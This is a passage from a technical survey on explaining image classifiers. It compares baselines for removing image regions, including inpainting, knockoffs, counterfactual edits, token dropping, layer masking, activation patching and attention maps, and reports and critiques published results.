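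Yi and colleagues trained a network, PatchSampler, to generate 8 × 8 patches given the surrounding 24 × 24 pixels. Replacing background patches with its samples barely changed the model's output. The researchers then removed pixels from 5,000 ImageNet photographs, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracked the class probability. The probability fell faster when the ranking came from PatchSampler's maps than from maps made with normally distributed fillings or simple colours. This held whether the test filled the removed pixels with grey or with generated content, so the result does not depend on the test using the same kind of filling as the maps.

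### An inpainter in place of grey and blur

An inpainter is a network trained to fill holes in images. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) adds an inpainter called DeepFill-v1 to three existing methods: occlusion with a sliding patch, LIME, and a version of Fong and Vedaldi's mask search.

They first tested how well different fillers remove an object. On 1,000 photographs of birds, they replaced the whole bird and counted how often a classifier still gave the right label:

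| Filling | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainter | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Noise gave the lowest accuracy, although it leaves a bird-shaped outline just as blur and grey do. Low accuracy here can therefore mean either that the evidence is gone or that the image has become too strange to classify.

Agarwal and Nguyen slid a 53 × 53 patch over the parts of 1,000 photographs that lay outside the object's bounding box. Grey patches changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, and inpainted ones by 0.04. Inpainting also reduced the missingness bias in LIME. The classifier assigned one of three labels (jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-woods, a mushroom) to about a fifth of LIME's greyed-out images, while its labels for the inpainted versions were spread almost evenly.

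The resulting maps also improved, but how much varied a lot between methods. These are the results on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and lower is better in every column. Localisation error is the share of maps whose bounding box misses the object. The deletion score is the average class probability as pixels are removed in order of importance.

| Method (usual filler) | Localisation error, usual filler | Localisation error, inpainter | Deletion score, usual filler | Deletion score, inpainter |
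|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (grey) | 41.9% | 38.95% | 0.1996 | 0.1769 |
| LIME (grey) | 28.05% | 26.55% | 0.1355 | 0.1171 |
| Revised mask search (blur) | 24.4% | 24.03% | 0.1530 | 0.1311 |

The deletion test replaced deleted pixels with grey, which should have favoured the grey versions of occlusion and LIME, so the better scores of the inpainting versions are fairly convincing. Inpainting improved the mask search's localisation very little. Before adding the inpainter, Agarwal and Nguyen had lowered the error from 29.35% to 24.4% by removing the search's size and smoothness penalties. They name the mask search with inpainting as the best method on the deletion test, but LIME with inpainting scored better in their own results.

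### FIDO

Chang and colleagues built a mask search around generated fillings from the start. Their method, FIDO ("fill-in the dropout"), looks for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the class score high:

1. Give every pixel a probability θ of staying visible, starting at 0.5.
2. Draw a batch of random masks from these probabilities.
3. Let a generator fill the holes in each masked image.
4. Run the classifier and adjust θ so that the score rises and fewer pixels stay visible.

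After 300 batches, the values of θ form the map. Every mask value is exactly 0 or 1, so the generator always has a definite hole to fill, unlike with Fong and Vedaldi's half-transparent masks.

Chang and colleagues compared six fillings on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They drew a box around each map's important pixels and scored it in two ways. Localisation error counts the boxes that don't match one drawn by a person. For the saliency metric, they cropped the photograph to the box, enlarged the crop and computed

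log(the box's share of the image) − log(class probability for the crop)

with the share never counted as less than 5%. Lower is better, and 0 means that the share equals the probability.

| Filling | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby visible pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder (a simpler generator) | 50.2% | 0.433 |
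| DeepFill-v1 | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The strongest generator is the best of the six on one measure and the worst on the other. Chang and colleagues expected something like this, because the smallest sufficient region need not cover a whole object. The saliency metric uses crops of the original photograph, without generated content, so the small regions do contain evidence for the class. In one example, the map included the net around a fish. Scoring the map against a box around the fish would count the net as an error, although the classifier may well have used it.

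However, FIDO finds these regions by keeping a few pixels and using the inpainter to generate the rest of the image. When Agarwal and Nguyen gave the same inpainter cut-out birds and had it fill in the background, the result contained feathers and beaks copied from the bird. A few visible pixels may therefore appear sufficient during the search because the inpainter has reproduced their content elsewhere in the image.

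Agarwal and Nguyen's mask search instead removes the object, so the inpainter only has to continue the background, which is what it was trained to do. Chang and colleagues had tried removal and rejected it because it produced more artefacts. An altered image can lose its label through a rise in any of the 999 other classes. The two papers thus recommend opposite searches with the same inpainter, Agarwal and Nguyen because of a weakness in generators and Chang and colleagues because of a weakness in classifiers. Agarwal and Nguyen's version had a lower localisation error in their own comparison, 24.03% against 27.9% for Chang and colleagues' FIDO, but a generator that could produce convincing backgrounds might reverse this result.

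FIDO also departs from the averaging formula. Yi and colleagues point out that DeepFill-v1 always fills a given hole the same way, so FIDO tests one plausible replacement instead of averaging over many.

### The husky and the snow

A realistic filling can also be too faithful to the original. Picard and colleagues illustrate this with a network that recognises a husky by the snow behind it, an example adapted from Ribeiro and colleagues. If the probe removes some of the snow, the inpainter fills the gap with snow again, based on the rest of the scene. It also fills the gap with snow if the probe removes the dog.

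Suppose the "husky" score is simply the snowy share of the picture, and the photograph is 70% snow and 30% dog:

| Replaced region | Score with grey | Score with an inpainter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Snow | 0 | 0.7 |
| Dog | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Replacing regions with grey correctly shows that the snow has an effect of 0.7 and the dog has none. With the inpainter, the snow appears irrelevant and the dog appears to count against "husky". Looking at the inpainted images would not reveal the problem, because they are realistic pictures of snow.

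Picard and colleagues conclude that such a filling is suitable only when the model doesn't rely on the background. It is therefore a poor way to find out whether the model does, which is often the purpose of a probe. They also show a diffusion model (a generator that builds images by removing noise step by step) reconstructing nearly the same picture from two very different masks, one scattered at random and one more structured. The two masks would get about the same deletion score, so the test would measure how well the generator reconstructs images more than how good the maps are.

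These examples are illustrations, and Picard and colleagues did not include an inpainter among the baselines they measured, so it is unclear how often the problem occurs in practice. It should be worst for evidence spread across the scene, such as snow, water or grass, and mildest for a compact object that the probe removes completely. Agarwal and Nguyen's birds are compact objects of this kind, which may partly explain why inpainting did so well there.

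This concern also applies to a result from Chang and colleagues, who masked random pixels in 1,000 photographs and found that the class probability stayed higher when the two trained generators replaced the pixels than when simple fillers did. They took this as a sign of quality, since random masking shouldn't hide the object. But a generator could also keep the probability high by restoring the object's missing pixels, which is a fault in a probe meant to remove them.

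### Knockoffs

Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021), in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, tried to fix this with fillings that are realistic but resemble the original content as little as possible. Statisticians developed knockoffs to test which variables in a dataset matter. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a variable. Swapping the copy with the original leaves the statistical pattern of the data unchanged, and the copy contains no information about the label beyond what the original variables provide. The aim is to make the copy as uncorrelated with the original as these conditions allow.

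Popescu and colleagues generated one knockoff image for each handwritten digit and ran FIDO's search, replacing pixels in the digit with pixels from its knockoff. They compared this with replacing pixels with the black of the background and with the output of an ordinary generator. On 2,966 digits, the saliency metric for the preservation search, where lower is better, was −0.228 with black, −0.334 with the generator and −0.391 with knockoffs.

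The scores behind the average varied widely between digits. Knockoffs did better on 3s, scoring −0.340 against the ordinary generator's 0.739, but the generator was slightly better on 4s, 5s, 6s, 7s and 9s. A knockoff of one digit often looks like another digit, so the knockoff maps could mark empty areas where an extra stroke would turn a 3 into an 8. A black baseline can't mark empty areas, such as the gap at the top of the handwritten 4. The method failed when the knockoff was another example of the same digit.

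Getting a useful knockoff also took some luck with the generator. A larger version overfitted and gave a worse balance between realism and difference from the original. The study left open whether anyone can make good knockoffs of photographs, where the generator would have to replace snow, for example, with something else that suits the scene.

### Changing a region until the label flips

Some methods choose the replacement content deliberately. In 2019, Goyal and colleagues introduced a method that takes two photographs with different labels, such as two species of bird, and looks for the fewest regions it can copy from the second into the first to change the first's label to the second's. It swaps cells of the network's internal feature maps. With 7 × 7 cells per image, there are 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible single swaps, and a greedy search makes the best available swap at each step until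 the label changes. The result is a pair of matching regions, such as the two birds' heads.

Copying needs a suitable second photograph. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues generate the new content instead in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2025). Earlier methods of this kind could edit the whole image. In one attempt to turn a jay into a bulbul, another bird, the edit changed the head, the feathers, the branch and the copyright caption, so it was unclear which change had flipped the label.

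Sobieski and colleagues choose a region in advance and change only the pixels inside it. They use a generator related to diffusion models and trained to fill in missing parts of images. At each step, the classifier's gradient pushes the region's content towards the target label while the generator keeps it realistic. The process can start from a partly noised version of the original content, which preserves more of it. The region can come from an integrated gradients map, a program that outlines a named object, or a user with a digital brush.

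Researchers found that using a brush to repaint either a cat's paws or its snout with tiger markings was enough for the model to label the image "tiger". Researchers also use counterfactual editing on chest X-rays.

It is tempting to conclude that the paws and the snout were what made the network answer "cat". The flip rates, the percentage of images whose label changed, are a reason not to. Besides regions that an attribution map ranked as important, Sobieski and colleagues tried irregular shapes matched to photographs at random:

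| Region | Zebra and sorrel horse | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked 10% of the image | 94.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Random shape, 10–20% | 87.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Top-ranked 20% | 97.4% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Random shape, 20–30% | 92.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

Replacing almost any region of moderate size can change the model's label if the generator can put anything there. A changed label is therefore weak evidence that the region's original content mattered.

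An experimenter can measure how much a region supports the model's answer by comparing the original content with an average over fillings, or use a generator to search for a single filling that changes the answer. These two probes can give different results for the same region. If 99 of 100 plausible fillings leave the label alone and one flips it, the region has little effect on average, but a good search will find the one that flips it. For example, an empty patch of sky does nothing to support the label "zebra", but painting a large horse there might well change the label to "sorrel".

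The reverse also happens when evidence is redundant. Each of the two seals supports the label, but replacing only one with water doesn't change it.

A flip does show that the new content, in that setting, is enough to produce the new label. This helps answer questions such as how a particular network distinguishes lemons from oranges. In one of Sobieski and colleagues' examples, making the lemons more orange was enough to flip the label, without changing the other fruit in the picture.

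### Changing one property by degrees

Even a correct map shows only where the evidence is. If the important region is a dog's coat, the network may be using its colour, its texture or the outline of the animal. Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, a paper from the 2026 WACV computer vision conference, vary a named property and leave the region open. They give an image-editing model an instruction such as to darken the fur, raise the strength of the edit in equal steps and record the classifier's output at each one. Their score is the average size of the slope:

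score = (1/n) · Σ |∂F/∂t| over the n steps

where F is the output and t is the strength of the edit. A score of 0.01 means that the output moves by about one percentage point per step. Taking absolute values keeps a rise and a later fall from cancelling out. For instance, an age classifier might give an older age as brown hair turns grey, then a younger one when it becomes platinum blond.

Random fluctuations also produce slopes, so Penzel and Denzler add a permutation test. They shuffle the outputs among the steps 10,000 times and recompute the score each time. If the output doesn't depend on the property, the real order should score about the same as the shuffled ones. For example, the outputs 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 change by 0.1 per step in that order, but by 0.23 on average in the order 0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2. They use a significance level of 0.01.

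They tried this on three networks that distinguish cats from dogs. One learned from ordinary photographs, one only from dark cats and light dogs, and one from the opposite. For a picture of a light-furred dog, the results were:

| Training photographs | Fur colour: score | Label flips? | Background brightness: score | Label flips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0099 | No | 0.00060 | No |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | Yes | 0.00006 | No |
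| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | Yes | 0.00013 | No |

All six effects are significant, even a negligible one of 0.00006. The test shows that an effect is systematic, but is a poor guide to its size. On this picture, the flips separate the ordinary network from the biased ones, but the score hardly does. The gap is clearer across all the dark-furred cats in the test set, where the average score is 0.0015 for the ordinary network and 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased ones.

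Penzel and Denzler also used the score to predict whether changing the fur colour would flip a label, and the predictions were right for 84.3% and 82.2% of the images on the two biased networks. Six attribution methods, judged by how much their maps changed after the edit, were right for at most 67.7%. The maps were not designed for this task, so the comparison mainly shows that a map is a poor substitute for testing the property directly.

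An editing model told to darken a dog's fur may alter something else too. Users can discard bad edits, but they may miss a change that affects only the network's output. Some properties can be varied without a generator. Penzel and Denzler blended photographed coloured patches into pictures of melanomas, because such patches often appear next to harmless moles in a well-known skin image archive. The score was 0.0053 for a ResNet18 trained on data with this bias, against 0.0006 for one trained without the patches, and adding the patches made the biased network label melanomas as harmless. They also photographed toy animals on a turntable and found that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, best matched each animal with its correct name when it was seen from the side.

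## Removing patches inside the network

The baselines in the last two sections all replace the patch with other pixels. An experimenter who can change how the network runs can instead leave the patch out of the computation or replace the network's internal representation of it. Leaving a patch out is easy in a vision transformer but takes a lot of work in a convolutional network.

### Dropping tokens and masking attention

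A ViT marks where each patch was in the image by adding a set of numbers, called a position code, to the patch's token. Its layers accept any number of tokens, so the experimenter can delete some before the first layer. As Jain and colleagues describe, the remaining tokens keep their original position codes, so a patch from the top left corner is still marked as top left. The class score comes from an extra token, the class token, which belongs to no patch and is never deleted.

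Attention masking has the same effect without deleting anything. In an attention layer, a token computes a raw value s for every token it could draw on, and the softmax function turns these values into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

Suppose the raw values for three patches are 2, 1 and 3, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. Setting the third raw value to a very large negative number makes its weight zero and raises the other two to 0.73 and 0.27. Setting the third weight to zero after the softmax would leave the others at 0.24 and 0.09, so the token would take in only a third of the usual amount of information.

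The masking has to apply in every layer. If it starts at layer 5, the first four layers have already spread content from the removed patches to the other tokens.

A convolutional network can't leave out a patch the way a transformer can leave out a token, because it slides small filters over a grid of numbers, and each filter needs a number in every cell it covers.

A token must also be either kept or dropped whole, so Jain and colleagues could not combine token dropping with Fong and Vedaldi's mask search, which needs values between 0 and 1. When a region had an irregular outline, they dropped every token it touched, which removed slightly more of the image than intended.

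### What is still unusual about the input

Dropping tokens introduces no false colour and reduces missingness bias. But it gives a ViT trained on whole photographs fewer tokens than the complete grid of 196 it received in training, with gaps between their positions.

In the ViT Shapley study, Covert and colleagues removed random patches in several ways and measured how far the class probabilities moved from those for the full image. The methods included attention masking, black pixels, tokens set to zero and patches from other photographs. With less than 25% of the patches removed, most methods changed the output only a little. When they removed more, the output drifted further with every method, including attention masking, unless they had fine-tuned the network on masked images. Some drift is correct because the removed patches contained evidence, but the fine-tuned networks drifted less,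 so part of the drift was avoidable.

After fine-tuning, attention masking and zeroed pixels worked about equally well. The case for leaving patches out is therefore strongest when the experimenter probes a network without fine-tuning it.

The fine-tuning hides a random number of patches and trains the new network to match the original's output on the whole image. The new network does this best by outputting the original's average output over all images that share the visible patches. This is the conditional average from the previous section, obtained without a generator, so it can also credit regions the original network ignores, such as the dog in the husky example.

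The shape of the gaps can also reveal what is missing. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, write that dropping tokens makes a transformer completely insensitive to the shape of the mask. The ViT Shapley study gives reason to doubt this, at least for retrained networks. When Covert and colleagues removed the patches that each method ranked highest and retrained the classifier on what was left, several methods beat ViT Shapley, which had led the tests without retraining. When they retrained without position codes, ViT Shapley led again for small numbers of removed patches. The retrained classifier had probably learned to recognise objects from the shape of the gap. A network trained only on complete images has not had the chance to learn this, but its input contains the same information when patches are removed.

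Very small sets of tokens can produce correct answers. Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024), in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, started with every patch masked and repeatedly restored the one that raised the confidence most. With 4% of the patches visible, or about eight out of 196, the classifier was right on 90% of the images, compared with 25% when Shapley values determined the order. Patches with high Shapley values often contain overlapping information, while this search favors patches that add new information. For a photograph of a duck, it chose some of the sea as well as the bird. These sets raise the same doubt as Carter and colleagues' tiny pixel sets.

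### Transformer Input Sampling

Englebert, Stassin and colleagues, in *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, turned token dropping into an attribution method, TIS. It works like RISE, except that the network's own activations (the numbers its layers compute) determine the masks:

1. Run the ViT on the whole image and store the activations. Each internal unit has one value per patch, which makes a rough map. ViT-Base has 12 layers of 768 units, so there are 9,216 maps.
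2. Sort the maps into 1,024 groups of similar ones and average each group.
3. For each average map, keep the 98 patches with the highest values and drop the other 98.
4. Run the network on the remaining tokens and record the class probability.
5. Give each patch the average probability over the runs that included it.

The last step divides by the actual number of runs, which avoids the chance variation in RISE's formula, though irrelevant patches still get a positive value.

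Englebert and colleagues tested the maps on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They rated each map by its insertion score (the average class probability as the test restores pixels in order of importance) minus its deletion score. With ViT-Base, TIS scored 0.11 to 0.12 higher than RISE whether the test filled pixels with the mean colour, blur, black or random values. Integrated gradients scored higher than TIS with blur (0.38 against 0.28) but only 0.08 to 0.11 with the other three fillers. The highest point of the TIS map fell inside the object's bounding box in 82% of images, compared with 75% for RISE. TIS and RISE differ in their masks as well as in how they remove patches, so these results don't show how much dropping tokens contributed.

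An example from Englebert and colleagues shows how the choice of score affects the map. The dataset labels a photograph of a bird "kite", but the network gave "bald eagle" a probability of 0.998 and "kite" 0.0004. The "bald eagle" map highlighted the bird, and the "kite" map highlighted the background. They take this as evidence that their maps are specific to a class. Another explanation is that the probabilities must add up to 1, so hiding the bird leaves more probability for the other classes. When they used the outputs from before the softmax, the "kite" map highlighted the bird too.

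TIS works with as few as 128 masks, and each run is faster because it processes half the tokens. It does not directly apply to transformers that process patches in a hierarchy, such as Swin.

### Carrying the mask through a convolutional network

Balasubramanian and Feizi developed layer masking to do something similar in convolutional networks. They were concerned about the mask's outline as well as its colour. Blacking out a pair of sunglasses exactly along the edge leaves a black shape that looks like sunglasses. The network may still output "sunglasses", and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that it relies on the face around them.

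Layer masking passes a mask along with the image from layer to layer. At a layer g with filters of k × k cells, it does the following:

1. Clear the hole, then fill a strip k cells wide along its inner edge. Each cell gets the average of its neighbours that already have values, working inwards.
2. Apply the layer's filters.
3. Update the mask, marking an output cell as visible if the filter covered at least one visible cell.

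In symbols, the image x and mask m become

(g(Pad_k(x, m)), MaxPool_k(m))

The padding prevents an abrupt change from image to zeros, which would activate the filters that detect edges. Discarding every output near the hole would also solve that problem, but the visible area would shrink at each layer until almost nothing was left. Near the end, where the network normally averages the whole grid, the method averages only the visible cells.

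The table shows results for ResNet-50 with 16 × 16 pixel patches. The first two columns give the accuracy averaged over all masked fractions. The last column, where lower is better, gives the accuracy after greying out the 20 patches that LIME ranked highest using that row's removal method.

| Removal | Random patches first | Most important patches first | Without LIME's top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
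| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.701 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.609 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.334 |

Replacing random patches with black or grey does more damage than replacing important ones. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that random patches form scattered squares that resemble a maze, while important patches tend to lie together. With layer masking, removing the important patches does more damage, as one would expect.

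To test whether the outline influences the network, they masked each object exactly, then cut the same mask into quarters and moved each to the opposite corner. The broken mask hides the same area but no longer has the object's shape. If the outline helps the network, accuracy should be higher with the intact mask. Switching from the broken mask to the intact one reduced accuracy most with layer masking, which suggests that layer masking reveals the least about the shape. For classes such as sunglasses and obelisk, the reduction was much smaller with black and grey fills, partly because these resemble the objects' real colours.

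The mask's colour can also mislead in the other direction. With a black mask over the bird, the network often labelled a prairie grouse "black grouse", which might lead an experimenter to underestimate how much the surroundings contribute. Training with grey patches made ResNet-50 much more tolerant of grey holes, but it still seemed to recognise sunglasses by their shape.

Layer masking puts some content into the hole, since the padding extends the surroundings inwards. It also requires a new version of every type of layer in the network.

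### Activation patching with a blank image

Activation patching leaves the set of tokens complete and swaps their contents. The experimenter runs a network on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and records how the output changes. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, use it to make attribution maps for ViTs. Their method, CAAP, takes a photograph and a blank image, which is white by default:

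1. Run the network on both images and store the activations of every token at every layer.
2. Choose a patch and its eight neighbours, a 3 × 3 block.
3. Start from the blank image's activations. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, replace those of the nine tokens with the ones from the photograph. A network with 24 layers gets replacements up to layer 16.
4. Recompute the class token through the layers, so that it draws on nine tokens from the photograph and blank tokens everywhere else. After the cutoff, recompute the nine tokens as well. The other tokens keep their blank values.
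5. Read the probability of the class and assign it to the patch in the middle of the block.
6. Repeat for every patch.

A shortcut produces the whole map in one run of the network instead of one run per patch. It creates a copy of the class token for each patch and restricts what each copy can attend to. Izadi and colleagues describe the shortcut as exact, but they describe recomputing only the class tokens, while the algorithm also recomputes the nine inserted tokens after the cutoff. Anyone reimplementing CAAP would have to resolve this discrepancy.

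CAAP is an internal version of the insertion rule, but it doesn't subtract the blank image's own score, so a patch with no effect gets that score and not zero. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) uses a more common measure, in which LD is the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one:

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

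If LD is 4 for the clean input, −2 for the corrupted input and 1 after patching, the inserted activations recover half of the difference. CAAP's raw probabilities can be used to rank the patches within one image but are harder to compare between images.

### How CAAP performed

Izadi and colleagues compared CAAP with ten other methods, including RISE, on large versions of four ViT families. The figures below are percentages from the May 2026 version of the paper. Lower scores are better for deletion, and higher scores are better for insertion, which starts from a blurred image. The pointing game measures how often the map's highest point lies on the object. "Rival" means the best of the ten other methods on that measure.

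| Network | Deletion: CAAP | Deletion: rival | Insertion: CAAP | Insertion: rival | Pointing: CAAP | Pointing: rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 42.7 | 48.6 | 73.4 | 71.8 | 73.4 | 53.1 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 34.4 | 44.3 | 75.9 | 75.8 | 74.2 | 56.3 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 43.1 | 49.2 | 80.1 | 78.0 | 41.4 | 45.3 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 31.6 | 31.8 | 64.8 | 69.5 | 82.8 | 70.3 |

CAAP has the best deletion score on all four networks, but its lead on DeiT3 is narrow, and four methods beat it there on insertion. The study used 500 images per dataset, but nearly all the pointing-game percentages are multiples of 1/128, so that test seems to have used only 128 images. If so, CAAP's deficit on DINOv2 is 53 hits against 58, which could easily be chance. Its leads on the other three networks are too large to explain that way.

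A more revealing comparison is with pasting the same 3 × 3 block of pixels into a blank image, which shows what the internal activations add:

| Network | Deletion: pixels | Deletion: CAAP | Insertion: pixels | Insertion: CAAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 55.6 | 42.7 | 69.5 | 73.4 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 43.9 | 34.4 | 75.3 | 75.9 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 49.8 | 43.1 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 33.3 | 31.6 | 64.5 | 64.8 |

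Replacing activations instead of pixels helps a lot on ViT-L/16 and very little on DeiT3. The paper also reports the insertion score minus the deletion score for both methods, but its figures for the pixel version are lower than the separate insertion and deletion columns imply. For CLIP it gives 14.9, but 75.3 − 43.9 is 31.4. If the separate columns are right, pasting pixels did slightly better on this combined measure than all ten rivals for CLIP and DINOv2. Much of CAAP's lead on those two models would then come from inserting 3 × 3 blocks rather than from working inside the network.

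On four convolutional networks, CAAP's combined score was only 0.2 to 2.2 points above that of simply blanking out each block in the photograph.

### Whose evidence is in a token?

By the middle layers, a token contains information from other patches as well as its own. Izadi and colleagues consider this an advantage, because pixel insertion misses evidence that depends on several patches together. In the "flock" example, pasting a single sheep into a blank image does not change the score. But that sheep's token from the full photograph may contain information about the other sheep, so inserting the token could raise the score.

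The same mixing makes the map harder to interpret. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, showed this with a 12-layer ViT they had fine-tuned to count black shapes on an empty background. They ran it on an image with shapes A and B and on a copy without B, then replaced A's activations in the one-shape run with those from the two-shape run. A's pixels are identical in both images, so activations that encoded only A would change nothing. Replacing them in the middle layers changed the count from 1 to 2.

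The effect was only partial in larger examples. With three shapes in the source image and one in the target, moving the shared shape's activations in the eighth or ninth layer raised the count to 2 but never to 3. CAAP's cutoff for a 12-layer network is layer 8, so stopping there would not exclude this kind of mixing. A network trained to count may mix information at different depths than an ordinary classifier does, but both should have the same basic problem.

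A high CAAP value therefore shows that a patch's representation supports the class in a blank setting, but the patch's own pixels may have contributed little. Background next to a sheep could score highly because its token has absorbed information about the sheep. To check, an experimenter could grey out the patch in the photograph, run the network again and insert the token from that run. If the class score is still high, the evidence came from elsewhere in the picture.

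Testing a single token can also miss evidence that is spread over many tokens. In Izadi and colleagues' tests, inserting one token without its neighbours gave the worst maps. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports a related problem in vision-language models, using pairs of pictures such as a blue and a yellow banana. Patching only the last token, as is usual with language models, left 90% to 98% of the answers unchanged, because the visual information is spread over many image tokens.

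The range of layers also changes the map. Izadi and colleagues tried every cutoff and found that the deletion score was best at intermediate depths, while the insertion score varied less. Early activations contain mostly simple features with little evidence for a class, and late ones mix in the background. Around CLIP's middle layers, patches of the same object attended to each other most strongly relative to other patches, which fits this account. But the researchers used the same images for these trials as for the comparison with rival methods, so the choice of two thirds may make CAAP look slightly better than it is.

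### Blank, zero and mean activations

CAAP replaces the surroundings with activations from a blank image, so it still has a baseline. Black, white, mean-coloured, noisy and blurred-noise blanks gave similar deletion and insertion scores, with modest differences in the pointing game. These results are averages, so individual maps could still differ. A blank is also not necessarily neutral, as Lerma and Lucas found with black.

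A token still takes part in attention after its activations are set to zero. In the earlier example with raw values of 2, 1 and 3, zeroing the third token would change its raw value to 0 in a simplified layer with no added constants. Its weight would fall from 0.67 to 0.09, whereas masking would make it exactly zero. Zero can also be an extreme value. If a unit's activation is normally between 4 and 6, no ordinary image would produce a 0.

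*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) replaces the image tokens of a vision-language model with an average over many question-and-picture examples, to suppress the visual content while keeping the activations statistically typical. The average is typical only in some respects. For example, if a unit's activation is +1 for half of all images and −1 for the rest, its mean is 0, a value that no image produces.

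Noise destroys the content more thoroughly. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough random noise to all the image tokens to bring accuracy down to chance, then restores one component of the network at a time and measures how much this recovers the correct answer. This locates the components that carry visual information, but the noise puts the network in a state far from any that an image would cause.

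For a narrow question, a second image that differs in one respect is often a better baseline than any of these, as in Huang and Chang's pictures with and without shape B. The result then reflects that one difference, and the rest of the network's state stays close to normal. CAAP can't use such an image because it needs a single baseline for every patch of every photograph. Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that CAAP's combination of photograph and blank tokens is unlike the activations the network normally produces. They report no harm to the results, but they compared only blank images, not zero or mean activations.

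## Whether attention weights show what a model uses

A transformer computes attention weights in every run, so they don't require the second run or the blank image that activation patching needs. They show where information moved, not how much it changed the score, although they look like an attribution map when plotted over the picture.

### From weights to a map

An attention layer computes three vectors for each token, called the query, the key and the value. One token's query and another's key determine how much attention the first gives the second, and the value is the content it takes in. With the vectors of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d for the length of a vector,

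A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Z = AV

Row i of A holds the weights that token i gives to every token, which add up to 1. Row i of Z is the mixture that token i receives. Each attention head has its own matrix A.

The simplest attention map comes from the last layer of a ViT. The experimenter takes the class token's row of A, averages it over the heads, drops the class token's weight on itself, and arranges the other 196 weights in a 14 × 14 grid.

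A last-layer map ignores everything that happened in earlier layers. Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema introduced in 2020 for language models, multiplies the weights of all L layers:

R = Ã_L · … · Ã_2 · Ã_1, with Ã_l = ½A_l + ½I

Here A_l is the average over the heads of layer l, and the identity matrix I represents what each token keeps of itself. Suppose the class token gives patch P a weight of 0.6 in layer 2, and P's token gives patch Q a weight of 0.5 in layer 1. Each weight is halved, so this route adds 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 to Q's value in the map.

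Neither map involves the output classes, so a photograph of a dog and a cat gets the same map whether the experimenter wants to explain "dog" or "cat".

### Why a large weight can have a small effect

Suppose the class token draws on three patches, and each patch's value vector pushes the "dog" logit up by some amount:

| Patch | Weight | Push from its value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
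| Sky | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| Dog | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Grass | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The attention map gives the sky 3.5 times the importance of the dog, but the dog contributes 17 times as much to the logit.

Blocking attention to the sky would mislead in another way. The softmax would share the sky's weight among the other patches, so the dog's weight would rise from 0.2 to 0.67 and the total from 0.635 to 2. Hardly any of that increase would come from the sky's content. *CFPO* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by changing the values and leaving the weights alone. It picks out the image tokens whose weights are more than two standard deviations above the mean and replaces their value vectors with the average over all image tokens. The paper uses this to train vision-language models, rewarding a model when the replacement changes its output, but it would also work as a probe.

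Information can also bypass attention. A layer adds Z to the token's existing vector, so the old content is carried forward regardless of the attention weights. If earlier layers had given the class token a push of 4 towards "dog", the layer in the example would raise it only to 4.635. Rollout accounts for this path but always gives it a weight of one half.

The weights also refer to tokens, which mix information from several patches, as in Huang and Chang's counting experiment. A high weight on the token for a patch of grass could therefore reflect information about the dog. Rollout is meant to trace this mixing, but it uses only the weights, not the content that moved between tokens.

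Some background tokens receive attention for reasons unrelated to what they depict. Timothée Darcet and colleagues found in 2023 that large ViTs use a few tokens in uninformative areas, such as plain sky, to store information about the whole image. These tokens have unusually large vectors and show up as bright specks in attention maps. When the researchers gave the networks a few extra tokens, called registers, that didn't correspond to any patch, the networks stored the information there instead and the specks disappeared.

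### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers first debated this question for text models. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace examined text classifiers with an attention layer on top of a recurrent network. The attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of importance, including the effect of deleting each word. For many inputs, they also found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, which makes it hard to treat either set of weights as the reason for the prediction.

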